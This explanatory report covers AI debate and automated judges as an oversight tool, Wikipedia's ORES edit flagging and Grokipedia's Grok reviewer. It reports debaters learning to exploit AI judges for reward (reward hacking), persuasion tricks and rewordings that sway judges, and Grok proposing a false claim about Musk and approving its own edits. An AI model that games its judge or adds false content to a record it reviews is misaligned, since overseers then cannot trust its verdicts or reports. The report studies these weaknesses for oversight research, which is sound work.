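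4. They debate that claim in the same way, until they reach one that a person can judge.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If he suspects one, he can give low probabilities to Alice's claims, and she has to show where he is wrong. If neither of them can find the flaw, Bob wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, with roughly as much computing power as the prover.

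An honest prover can win too, but only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its claims. If an argument needs 100 independent claims to be true, and each is 99.9 percent likely, the argument is about 90 percent likely to hold. At 99 percent each, this drops to about 37 percent. A person can hardly tell 99 from 99.9 percent, so an argument like this could fail even if it was correct. A programmer who runs many overlapping tests makes a more stable case, because no single test has to be conclusive.

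The method therefore rejects some true arguments to keep out false ones. A revised version from July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability. The theorem is about idealized debaters, so it doesn't show how well real language models would estimate the probabilities.

### What the power to strike changes

In these proposals, the judge never removes a statement. A judge that can also strike contributions makes many more decisions, and a true case may need several contributions to survive. If it needs $n$ of them, and the judge wrongly strikes each with probability $e$, then

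$$P(\text{all survive}) = (1-e)^n$$

If the judge wrongly strikes contributions at a rate $e$ of 0.1, all five contributions survive 59 percent of the time. If $e$ is 0.2, they all survive 33 percent of the time. These figures are illustrative and assume that the errors are independent. For all five to survive 90 percent of the time, the judge could wrongly strike only about 2 percent of contributions. In the test of Wikipedia's neutrality policy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged 30 percent of the neutral sentences. At that rate, all five contributions would survive 17 percent of the time.

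Real errors probably wouldn't be independent. A judge biased against a certain style might strike all five of a debater's contributions or none of them. If it struck all five for 10 percent of debaters, 90 percent of true cases would survive intact, but all the losses would fall on debaters who wrote in that style. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found a related problem on panels of AI judges. The judges tended to make the same mistakes, so adding more judges did not reliably improve the verdict.

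Letting debaters restate a struck contribution once would help if the judge's errors were random. The chance of permanently losing a contribution would fall from 10 percent to 1 percent, and all five contributions would survive 95 percent of the time. But a judge with a consistent bias would strike the restated version too.

The calculation also leaves out the benefits of striking. A judge that struck invented quotations would make lying harder, which might justify losing some true cases. To find out, researchers would have to run the same debates with and without striking and compare the verdicts.

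None of the debate experiments below does this. The closest experiment tested whether AI judges can disregard information. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes research by Kapetanovic and colleagues, who showed AI judges the scores that an answer had received earlier. The judges' own scores moved toward the earlier ones, even when the instructions said to disregard them. The experiment used scores rather than arguments, but the result suggests that telling an AI judge to ignore a statement doesn't have the same effect as deleting it. Since a judge has to read a statement to decide whether to strike it, it would be safer for one model to make that decision and another to judge the edited debate.

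### Human judges and persuasive techniques

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debaters can sway people without better evidence. The experiment used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI system accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The debaters described the scene, made their accusations and then answered each other, using only facts from the story.

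The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments with one of four techniques: anchoring, which uses early information to color later judgments; logical fallacies; professional-sounding jargon; or extra length. They applied each technique to both the true and the false side, in two versions. With one unaltered debate per story, this made

$$4 \times (1 + 4 \times 2 \times 2) = 68 \text{ debates.}$$

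The analysis included 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. On average, the techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them. The first speaker won 67 percent of verdicts when using a technique and 50 percent when the second speaker used one. The shift is about half of that gap because the first speaker's share in an unaltered debate would fall roughly midway between the two figures.

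The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, so the techniques probably had some effect, but its size is uncertain. The estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, and none was statistically significant alone. The longer speeches contained an additional reason, so people may have been responding partly to content.

Liu and colleagues also chose manipulated debates that were likely to sway judges. Six AI models judged each one, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore probably overstate the effect of a typical attempt. They may better reflect what happens in training, where a debater can try many approaches and learn from the ones that win.

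People might resist these techniques if they could spot them. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so some people may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

Speaking order also seemed to matter. People were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful debater spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. But in each story the same side spoke first every time, so the two percentages come from different stories. Each group had only two stories, and the innocent suspects in one group may simply have looked guiltier.

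People who explained their verdicts by pointing to physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who gave other reasons. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges toward evidence, but they haven't tested whether this would make people more accurate.

### Human judges with prior beliefs

Debate can help people even when they start with strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In others, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. The judges could ask questions in both kinds of session. The table shows the percentage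 of correct verdicts.

| Judges' prior views | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Skeptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, but the groups responded differently to a single adviser. People with mainstream views did worse with the adviser, mostly because it talked them out of correct answers. This happened in 22.9 percent of their sessions with an adviser and 8.6 percent of their sessions with debate. For skeptical people, debate's advantage over the adviser was too small to be statistically significant.

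Whether debate leads to better verdicts than an adviser depends on how often the adviser is wrong. In the study's detailed results, people reached the right verdict about 84 percent of the time when the adviser was right and 37 percent when it was wrong. At those rates, an adviser that was right more than about 70 percent of the time would have led to better verdicts than debate did. Debate is therefore most useful when nobody knows how far to trust the adviser, which is the situation oversight is meant for.

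*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also found that debate helped people, in a larger experiment with 507 people across five conditions. The questions were about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question in turns of up to 100 words. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate, while a single adviser made no significant difference.

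The people who read debates started below 50 percent accuracy, so guessing again would have improved their results somewhat. Still, they ended above chance, with 61 percent right overall. Among those who afterward rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74 percent were right. A human judge's confidence could therefore help decide which verdicts need checking.

Groups of people judged debates more accurately by voting than by discussing them. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. In a separate condition, people who read a debate and then discussed it with one another were right 63.0 percent of the time before the discussion and 62.2 percent afterward.

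### AI judges of the same kinds of debate

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges, which scored lower than the debaters on standard tests. These are the results for six of the judges when the researchers assigned them no beliefs.

| AI judge | Percent right before debate | Percent right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
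| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Gemma is much smaller than the other models, and after the debates it did no better than chance. The large models already knew most of the answers, so debate could do little to help them, whereas most of the human judges had to rely on the debaters for information.

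To imitate prior beliefs, the researchers also instructed AI judges to hold either a true or a false view of the general topic. Claude Sonnet 4 then hardly changed its answers. With a false view, it was right 13.1 percent of the time before the debate and 8.1 percent after. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also given false views, improved from 3.5 to 20.2 percent. These figures may reflect obedience more than belief, because a model told to hold a view may defend it whatever the evidence.

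Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges that imitated people of particular backgrounds and beliefs. After debates about COVID-19, these judges were right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.8 percent for AI judges without a role and 70.1 percent for people. Playing a role doesn't give a model any medical knowledge, so it isn't clear why it helped. The models may have seen some of the claims during training.

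In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when debate helps an AI judge. One model solved a programming problem or visual puzzle and defended its answer. A critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Unlike in most earlier experiments, no model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

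Adding the critic raised the judge's F1, averaged over correct and incorrect answers, by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings of models. The judges improved mainly by approving fewer wrong answers. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In the successful pairings, the judges also checked the critic's objections, for instance by working through an input that was supposed to make the program fail. In the other two, they tended to report that the critic disagreed without checking the objection.

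Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect, so a single critique might be enough in such cases. But Elasky and colleagues had only five pairings, so they can't be sure that the critic's advantage made the difference rather than the models' general ability. They also chose problems that a computer can check, and a judge may find it harder to verify an objection about history or politics.

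AI judges face a harder test when debaters train against them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies training in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Debate made the models less likely to earn rewards by exploiting the judge's weaknesses, but only with limits on the debaters. Without such limits, the paper predicts that debaters will learn to exploit the judge by default. Length limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they could also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error.

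### Length and order effects in AI judges

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four older models, including GPT-4o, rank the arguments in a debate. It compared the models' rankings with those from a formula called QuAD, which starts every argument with a score of 0.5. Supporting arguments raise the score and attacking ones lower it, and an attack counts for less if other arguments have weakened it.

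With simple instructions, the models' rankings of arguments from an online debate encyclopedia had an average correlation of only 0.11 with the formula's. They did best on the shortest quarter of the arguments, at 0.42, and worst on the second-longest quarter, at 0.11. Their accuracy also depended on where an argument appeared. Giving the models three examples with step-by-step reasoning raised the overall correlation to 0.46 and almost removed the effect of length, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.69 for every quarter. It also reduced the effect of position but did not remove it.

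Longer debates remained difficult. On the play *Twelve Angry Men*, the best method scored 0.43 for an act with 11 arguments, but 0.33 for one with 39 and 0.28 for one with 33.

A judge can agree with the formula and still judge badly, because the formula doesn't account for whether arguments are true. Every argument starts with the same score, so an unanswered false statement can outrank a true one that someone has attacked.

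A judge's preference can also flip when someone reverses the order of two answers. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured this by showing AI judges every pair of answers in both orders. If $y_{ij}$ is 1 when the judge prefers answer $i$, −1 when it prefers $j$ and 0 for a tie, then a consistent judge gives

$$y_{ij} = -y_{ji}$$

Even the best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, broke this rule in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. These cases compared answers by the same model, which were often close in quality, so some flips may have done little harm. Having the judge write its own grading criteria first reduced the inconsistency by 16.1 percent, which would turn 25 flips into about 21. Human judges were no more consistent than the models, with inconsistent judgments about a third of the time on complex questions.

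Better models seem to be less affected. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a very small model changed 32 percent of its verdicts when the order changed, compared with 12 to 15 percent for models from the company MiniMax. The small model also favored answers padded with empty text much more often. These results come from one dataset and eight judges.

In a debate, order affects what each side can answer, as well as what the judge reads first. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found that an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, favored the second speaker when debaters took turns. The second speaker could answer everything the first had said, and also had the last word. Liu and colleagues' human judges favored the first speaker, so a correction designed for people could make an AI judge's bias worse.

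To keep speaking order from deciding the verdict, researchers can have both debaters write each round without seeing the other's new speech, and then show the judge both orders. If the verdict changes with the order, they can call the debate a tie or ask a person to judge it. Swapping the speeches in a finished debate doesn't work, because a reply makes no sense before the statement it answers.

The 2025 study by Carro and colleagues also shows that rating arguments and picking a winner can give different results. It used moral dilemmas and other questions without agreed answers. Models were more persuasive when they defended positions they had favored beforehand, which fits the claim that lying is harder. But another AI judge, comparing single arguments, gave higher ratings to those that went against the debater's own view, particularly for clarity and relevance. A judge that rewarded well-made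 arguments could therefore favor debaters who didn't believe what they were arguing.

In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models score 631 debate speeches that 15 people had each rated from 1 to 5. The larger models mostly agreed with people about which speeches were better, but gave lower scores, especially to text from older AI systems. One model scored speeches written by GPT-2 almost two points below the human average. The best AI judges then rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of expert human debaters. People didn't rate the new speeches, so they may not share this preference. None of the ratings measured whether a speech was true.

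### Claimed authority and majority opinion

AI judges lack some of the reasons arbitrators may have for favoring editors with social capital, but signs of an author's status can still sway them. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tested this by labeling answers by source and checking whether swapping the labels changed the verdict. The judges most favored answers attributed to an expert, followed by those attributed to a human, an AI system, and an unknown author. In comparisons of creative writing, swapping the labels "human" and "LLM" shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 percent and Gemini's by 22 percent.

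A label can be useful evidence when a judge can't check an answer, since experts are usually right more often than strangers. But in these tests the researchers assigned the labels, and a debater could also call itself an expert.

Letting the judge check the facts doesn't always solve the problem. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an AI agent had moved a database, and two AI judges inspected the result. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. But one had also seen a false warning attributed to an expert, and it deferred to the warning despite its own evidence, failing the agent with a score of 0.70 instead of 0.99.

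Majority opinion may be an even stronger influence. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) compares how much seven cues moved AI judges' scores on nine sets of questions. It reports averages for only one direction, in which a claim about what most people believe had the largest effect, at 1.56, compared with 0.79 for a claim of authority and 0.60 for extra length. Early votes in Wikipedia's deletion debates might similarly influence an AI judge, even if they don't influence administrators.

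These effects vary with the task. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites an earlier test for six biases, including deference to the majority, that found signs of bias in about 40 percent of comparisons. By contrast, *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites a 2026 study in which AI judges often ignored a wrong reference answer. Developers would therefore have to test their chosen judge on the kinds of claims debaters are likely to make.

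AI judges also defer to one another. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then discussed it. Judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 8.2 percent for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 53.8 percent of the minority gave in.

Without a consensus requirement, minority judges gave up the correct answer 25.8 percent of the time when their assigned view was true, but adopted it only 17.7 percent of the time when their assigned view was false. Panels that mixed different models and personas showed the reverse pattern. With seven judges, discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, while panels of identical judges did slightly worse.

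Developers could reduce some of these effects by hiding names, titles and vote counts, and by recording each judge's verdict before it sees the others'. But a debater can still write "most experts agree" in the argument. The judge would do better to ask which experts and check what they wrote than to strike the claim, which may be true and relevant.

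## Automated judges already in use: Wikipedia's edit scoring and Grokipedia's reviewer

Two online encyclopedias already use automated judges on real contributions. On Wikipedia, models estimate how likely each edit is to be damaging, and people decide how to respond. On Grokipedia, xAI's model Grok decides whether to accept the changes that readers suggest.

### How Wikipedia scores edits

For years, the scores came from ORES (Objective Revision Evaluation Service), which estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that an edit is damaging. Its models combine many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker explain in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (2020) that the models were trained on edits that volunteers had labeled as damaging or harmless, and on edits by established editors, which the developers assumed were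 harmless.

The volunteers couldn't see who had made the edits they labeled, so their opinions of newcomers shouldn't have affected the labels. The assumption about established editors is riskier, because it may have trained the models to favor edits by a certain type of person. When TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared the models' predictions with the volunteers' labels, they found a bias against people who edit without an account and a much smaller bias against account holders without a user page, Wikipedia's version of a profile. Most committed editors create a user page early on, so a missing one suggests that an editor is new.

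An interface called RCFilters turns the scores into colored flags, with yellow for "maybe damaging", orange for "likely damaging" and red for "very likely damaging". The flags appear next to edits on the public list of recent changes and on editors' watchlists, which show changes to pages the editors follow. Editors have to switch RCFilters on, and by default they see only the orange and red flags. The yellow threshold is low, so it catches most damage but also flags many harmless edits. The red threshold misses more damage, but its flags are correct more often.

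Someone still has to look at a flagged edit and revert it, except in the clearest cases, where Wikipedia lets programs act alone. ClueBot NG removes obvious vandalism, and on some language editions other bots revert edits that score above the red threshold.

ORES looks for damaging edits but doesn't check whether a claim is true. It probably would not have flagged Tatzref's misleading sentence about returned Jewish property, because the sentence had a real quotation and a citation.

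The Wikimedia Foundation has since replaced ORES with Lift Wing, which took over the ORES models and runs newer ones that estimate the risk that someone will revert an edit. If the newer models learn from past reverts, they could pick up the bias that blind labeling was supposed to keep out. The experiment described next used ORES, so its figures may not hold for the newer models.

### Comparing nearly identical edits

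Moderators often judge an edit partly by its author, and look harder at edits by people without accounts. A flag could make this worse by making a biased model's output seem authoritative. It could also help by pointing out bad edits from people whom moderators usually trust. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried to find out which happens. Halfaker, a co-author, helped develop ORES, but the study reports both favorable and unfavorable results for the system.

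Flagged edits are worse on average than unflagged ones, so the researchers compared only edits that scored within 0.03 of a threshold. Edits that score 0.01 above the yellow threshold are probably about as good as edits that score 0.01 below it, but only the higher-scoring ones get a flag. If people revert the flagged edits much more often, the flag is the likely reason. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

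The study covered 23 language editions from January 2019 to March 2020. It counted an edit as reverted if somebody other than its author undid it within 48 hours. In slightly simplified notation, the model was

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b(s-c) + F\,[\tau + d(s-c)]$$

Here $p$ is the chance of a revert, $s$ is the edit's score and $c$ is the threshold. $F$ is 1 if the score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise, and $a$ is a baseline for each language edition. The terms $b$ and $d$ account for people reverting more edits as scores rise. The effect of the flag is $\tau$, the jump in $p$ at the threshold.

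For the yellow flag, $\tau$ was 1.23, which means the flag multiplied the odds of a revert by about 3.4. On English Wikipedia, people reverted about 5.7 percent of edits just below the yellow threshold, or odds of about 0.06. The flag raised the odds to about 0.2, which is a revert rate of about 17 percent. The orange flag raised the revert rate from about 25 to 47 percent, and the red one from about 73 to 80 percent.

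This is better causal evidence than most of the evidence in Wikipedia's records, because editors have little control over which side of a threshold they land on. The result for red flags is the least certain, because the bots that act on red scores could have caused some of the jump.

The same result shows a problem with thresholds. Although the rule was consistent, two edits of nearly the same quality had very different chances of surviving because one scored slightly higher. TeBlunthuis and colleagues question whether designers should use thresholds at all, and point to Huggle, an anti-vandalism tool that sorts edits by risk so that people check the riskiest first.

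### How flags affected different groups

The flags changed how people treated registered editors more than how they treated unregistered ones. The table shows the average percentage of edits that people reverted on either side of the two lower thresholds.

| Author of the edit | Just below yellow | Just above yellow | Just below orange | Just above orange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered | 13.5 | 19.2 | 33.5 | 50.2 |
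| Registered | 4.6 | 14.3 | 15.5 | 44.5 |

Without a flag, moderators were much more forgiving of registered editors than of unregistered editors whose edits had the same score. The yellow flag narrowed the gap from 8.9 percentage points to 4.9, and the orange flag narrowed it from 18 points to 5.7. At the red threshold, where there are far fewer edits, the flag had a somewhat stronger effect on unregistered editors.

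The two groups' revert rates became more equal because registered editors had many more edits reverted, not because unregistered people had fewer reverted. Similar revert rates can also be misleading if the goal is equal accuracy. ORES is biased against unregistered people, so their edits are probably better on average than registered editors' edits with the same score. Suppose 100 edits from each group get the same score, and 40 of the registered editors' edits are damaging but only 30 of the unregistered people's are. Reverting 45 edits from each group would make the revert rates equal, but it would remove at least 15 good edits by unregistered people and might remove as few as five by registered editors.

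Among editors with accounts, the yellow flag seems to have put newcomers at a greater disadvantage. It raised the revert rate from 5.6 to 18.1 percent for account holders without a user page, but only from 4.0 to 7.4 percent for those with one. The study found no clear difference between these groups at the other two thresholds. Flags may replace some of the clues moderators use to judge editors, such as a missing account, while reinforcing others. Well-meaning newcomers make many of the edits that get yellow flags, and earlier research found that newcomers often leave after someone removes their work.

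TeBlunthuis and colleagues also asked whether the reverts were deserved. They couldn't check millions of edits by hand, so they counted how often a third editor undid the revert. When the reverted editor was unregistered, this happened to 3.08 percent of reverts just below the orange threshold and 2.81 percent just above it. At the red threshold, the figure fell from 3.33 to 2.92 percent. The researchers take this as evidence that flags help moderators make fewer mistakes.

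The evidence is fairly weak. A third editor may see the flag too and hesitate to restore an edit marked "likely damaging" even if it is fine. The percentages also don't show that the number of disputed reverts increases. Out of 1,000 unregistered edits just below the orange threshold, people would revert 335, and others would undo about 10 of those reverts. Just above it, people would revert 502, and others would undo about 14. For account holders without user pages, the study detected no effect on disputed reverts.

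### Grok as editor and reviewer

Grokipedia readers cannot edit articles directly. They highlight a passage and fill in a form describing the change they want, optionally with sources. Grok then approves or rejects the suggestion and gives its reasons. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) describes Grok as a centralized reviewer.

Grokipedia opened on October 27, 2025, with about 885,000 articles, nearly all sharing a title with a Wikipedia article. Hadad and colleagues found that Grok was more likely to rewrite a Wikipedia article if its editors had recently been reverting each other. Grok was therefore setting the wording of many articles while Wikipedia's editors were still arguing about it.

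In the first few months, Grok answered half of all suggestions within roughly three minutes, according to a figure from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism cited in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026). The Tow Center also found that Grok was increasingly reviewing its own suggestions. By early 2026, Grok was making more than three quarters of all suggestions, the Columbia Journalism Review reported in *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). It accepted about two thirds of its own suggestions and 70 percent of people's.

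These similar rates don't show that Grok treated both groups equally, because nobody measured which suggestions were better. If Grok's were much worse, a fair reviewer would have accepted far fewer of them. At least one of Grok's suggestions was false. On January 31, it suggested adding to Elon Musk's article that the files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned him, although a batch released the day before mentioned him several times. CJR doesn't report whether Grok approved the suggestion.

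Grok also rejected one of its own proposed edits as "minor interpersonal conflict". The edit would have added to the article on the politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host. That was a sensible ruling about relevance, but a model may find it harder to catch its own factual errors.

DiResta and Robertson later collected 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages. They found the pages through Grokipedia's search box, which lists the most viewed matches first, so the sample leans toward popular subjects. Two Grok accounts made 57.8 percent of the suggestions. That share is lower than the Tow Center's figure, probably because the data cover a longer period, including months in which Grok made no suggestions.

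Thirteen people made nearly 40,000 of the human requests, or 42.6 percent, while more than half of the contributors made only one. The most active person submitted over 8,000 corrections on 4,000 pages. That may be diligence, and Wikipedia also depends on a small core of editors. But on Wikipedia other people can object to what a prolific editor writes, while on Grokipedia a person who worked out what Grok tends to accept could have a lot of influence without persuading anyone.

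People also sent Grok a different mix of cases than Wikipedia's editors deal with. Hadad and colleagues compared 845 pages that people had edited, or tried to edit, on both sites in the autumn of 2025. Wikipedia's editors focused on subjects in the news, such as the death of Dick Cheney. Grokipedia's contributors preferred Musk and his companies, Adolf Hitler, Vladimir Putin and long-running controversies such as climate change. Hadad and colleagues warn that this difference may be an effect of Grokipedia's early days. Still, many contributors take sides on these subjects, so a reviewer needs to be hard to manipulate.

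### Rewording a request

Grok seems to have been fairly easy to sway. *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, a report by the technology site The Verge, describes two requests about the article on Musk, which quoted him linking the fall of Rome to low birth rates. A user suggested that someone verify the statement, and Grok rejected this at length as unnecessary. It then accepted a similar request in different words and added the kind of information it had just called unnecessary.

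Two rulings can't show how often this happened, and human editors contradict one another too. But even a small error rate becomes a problem if people can keep trying. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves 10 percent of bad suggestions, and each rewording has the same independent chance. Someone who tries five wordings gets at least one approved with probability

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

On Wikipedia, a person who kept making the same request would leave a record that other editors could notice, and could face a complaint for disruption. A reviewer that judged each request separately would miss the pattern.

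Correct suggestions can also fail. The journalist Charlie Savage (2026), in *Fixing Grokipedia’s Fake News*, describes an attempt to remove events that Grok had invented, along with the articles that supposedly reported them. Grok rejected the correction, partly on the grounds that it offered no "demonstrable improvements". Savage points out that asking for evidence is reasonable when someone disputes a date, but there is no source to cite for the fact that an imaginary event never happened. He suggested trying again with a Justice Department press release giving the date of a real plea agreement, presumably because the date would contradict part of the invented story.

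The difficulty comes from where Grok put the burden of proof. It treated the existing text as correct until somebody disproved it, whereas Wikipedia's verifiability policy puts the burden on whoever adds or restores a claim, so an editor can remove an unsupported claim without proving it false. Grok's default is a bad one for any judge whose own model wrote the text.

### How the record changed

At first, the public could not see what Grok had decided. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, reported in November 2025 that readers had no way to view the edits to an article. The Verge saw a counter showing 22,319 approved edits, but couldn't find out what they were or who had suggested them. Grokipedia later had a public log of suggestions for each article and a live feed that the Tow Center copied for its analysis. The feed stopped working sometime between mid-January and early March 2026.

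The Tow Center's copy is valuable because the official log later changed. On March 14, Grok apparently rewrote much of the encyclopedia. Each suggestion in the log was tied to a highlighted passage, and when the rewrite removed that passage, some approved suggestions began to appear as rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found". For example, the Tow Center's copy lists 10 approved edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales. Nine of them now appear in the official log as rejected, although the article seems to include the changes.

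This was probably a software fault rather than an attempt to hide anything. But anyone relying on the current log would think Grok had rejected nine suggestions that it had accepted. Wikipedia's edit histories are harder to corrupt this way because anyone can compare the saved versions.

After April 24, Grok stopped making decisions on suggested edits. DiResta and Robertson noticed suggestions that had been waiting for more than six weeks, and wondered whether Grok was skipping suggestions on sensitive subjects. To test this, they submitted an uncontroversial fact, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. That suggestion also received no decision, nor did suggestions about a minor football club. On the article about ChatGPT, Grok had approved 12 edits on April 24 and none after that.

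The researchers then compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24 to check whether Grok was still changing articles without logging the changes. The main text was the same in all of them. xAI made no announcement that Grok had stopped, and 13,002 suggestions were waiting by August. Spam doesn't seem to have been the reason Grok stopped, since 97 percent of all the suggestions were tagged as factual updates and Grok had been handling them normally until then.

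The outdated articles may have affected people who never visited the site. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, compared with roughly 25 million of Wikipedia.

CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), a Turkish report from September 30, found that Grok was processing readers' suggestions again. The next day, *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported a new version of Grokipedia, with recent edits on the front page and a redesigned page for following changes live. The figures on approvals and contributors predate the halt, so they may not describe how Grok reviews suggestions now.

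### Advising and deciding

People disagree with ORES often enough that it matters who makes the final decision. On English Wikipedia, people left in place about 53 percent of the flagged edits that scored just above the orange threshold and about 83 percent of those just above the yellow one. If ORES had removed everything it flagged, it would have removed all of those edits. Some probably survived only because nobody looked at them, so the percentages don't measure how often people deliberately overruled the model.

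But human review is not a fully independent check. Edits on both sides of the yellow threshold were of the same kind, yet a small colored mark made people three times as likely to revert them. The same could happen when debate is used for oversight, if an AI system marked statements as "likely misleading" for a human judge. The marks could determine the outcome of many debates, even though the judge would formally decide them.

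An editor can challenge a revert on Wikipedia through the usual dispute process, and other editors can restore the work without asking permission. The options that Savage and The Verge describe for Grokipedia amount to asking Grok again. A second try can correct a random mistake, but if Grok consistently mishandles a kind of request, it will probably repeat the error.

Wikipedia's editors also have some control over the scoring system. The developers changed the thresholds partly in response to community feedback, and any editor can ignore the flags. xAI controls Grokipedia's reviewer. It isn't clear how far Musk can influence Grok's decisions, according to CJR, but the internet researcher Ryan McGrady told the magazine that Grokipedia is "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project". When reviewing stopped in April, the 13 most active contributors had no more power to correct an article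 than anyone else. If Wikipedia's scores disappeared for three months, editors would probably miss more vandalism, but they could still fix whatever they found.

Wikipedia's design also needs enough volunteers to review the flagged edits, while Grok answered in minutes without any. A small forum with two moderators might reasonably let a model decide routine cases, if people could appeal to a moderator and the forum kept a permanent copy of each decision and the text it applied to. The moderators would read only the appeals, so they wouldn't learn of mistakes that nobody appealed.

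### What live decisions cannot show about accuracy

Before the halt, Grok approved 76.5 percent of factual suggestions. The real figure may have been higher if some approvals had been relabeled in the log by the time DiResta and Robertson collected them. But an approval rate is weak evidence of accuracy. Suppose 765 out of 1,000 suggestions deserve approval. A perfect reviewer approves exactly those. A reviewer that picks 765 at random has the same approval rate but makes about 360 mistakes, approving about 180 bad suggestions and rejecting about 180 good ones.

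The tag for factual updates doesn't show whether the new fact is right, because it only describes the type of change. A three-minute decision could be careful or careless, since a model can read a source much faster than a person.

Errors in the finished articles are only indirect evidence about the reviewer, since a mistake may remain because Grok rejected a correction or because nobody suggested one. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) still found many errors in November, after reviewing had resumed, although he also thought Grok was good at finding obscure details. In the audit, four AI judges found more political bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, but they too assessed the articles rather than the rulings on suggested edits.

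Wikipedia's records have the same gap. The flagging experiment shows that flags caused reverts, but not how many of those reverts were right. To find out, researchers could have experts check a random sample of decisions from each site against the sources, without seeing who wrote the change or what the machine decided. The sample would need to include rejected suggestions and unflagged edits, or it would miss good suggestions that were rejected and bad edits that were never flagged.

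Testing how easily people can steer Grok would require submitting true and false suggestions, each in many different wordings. Doing so on the live site could put false claims into articles that people and other AI systems rely on. xAI could run the test safely on a private copy, but outside researchers would need its permission to do the same.
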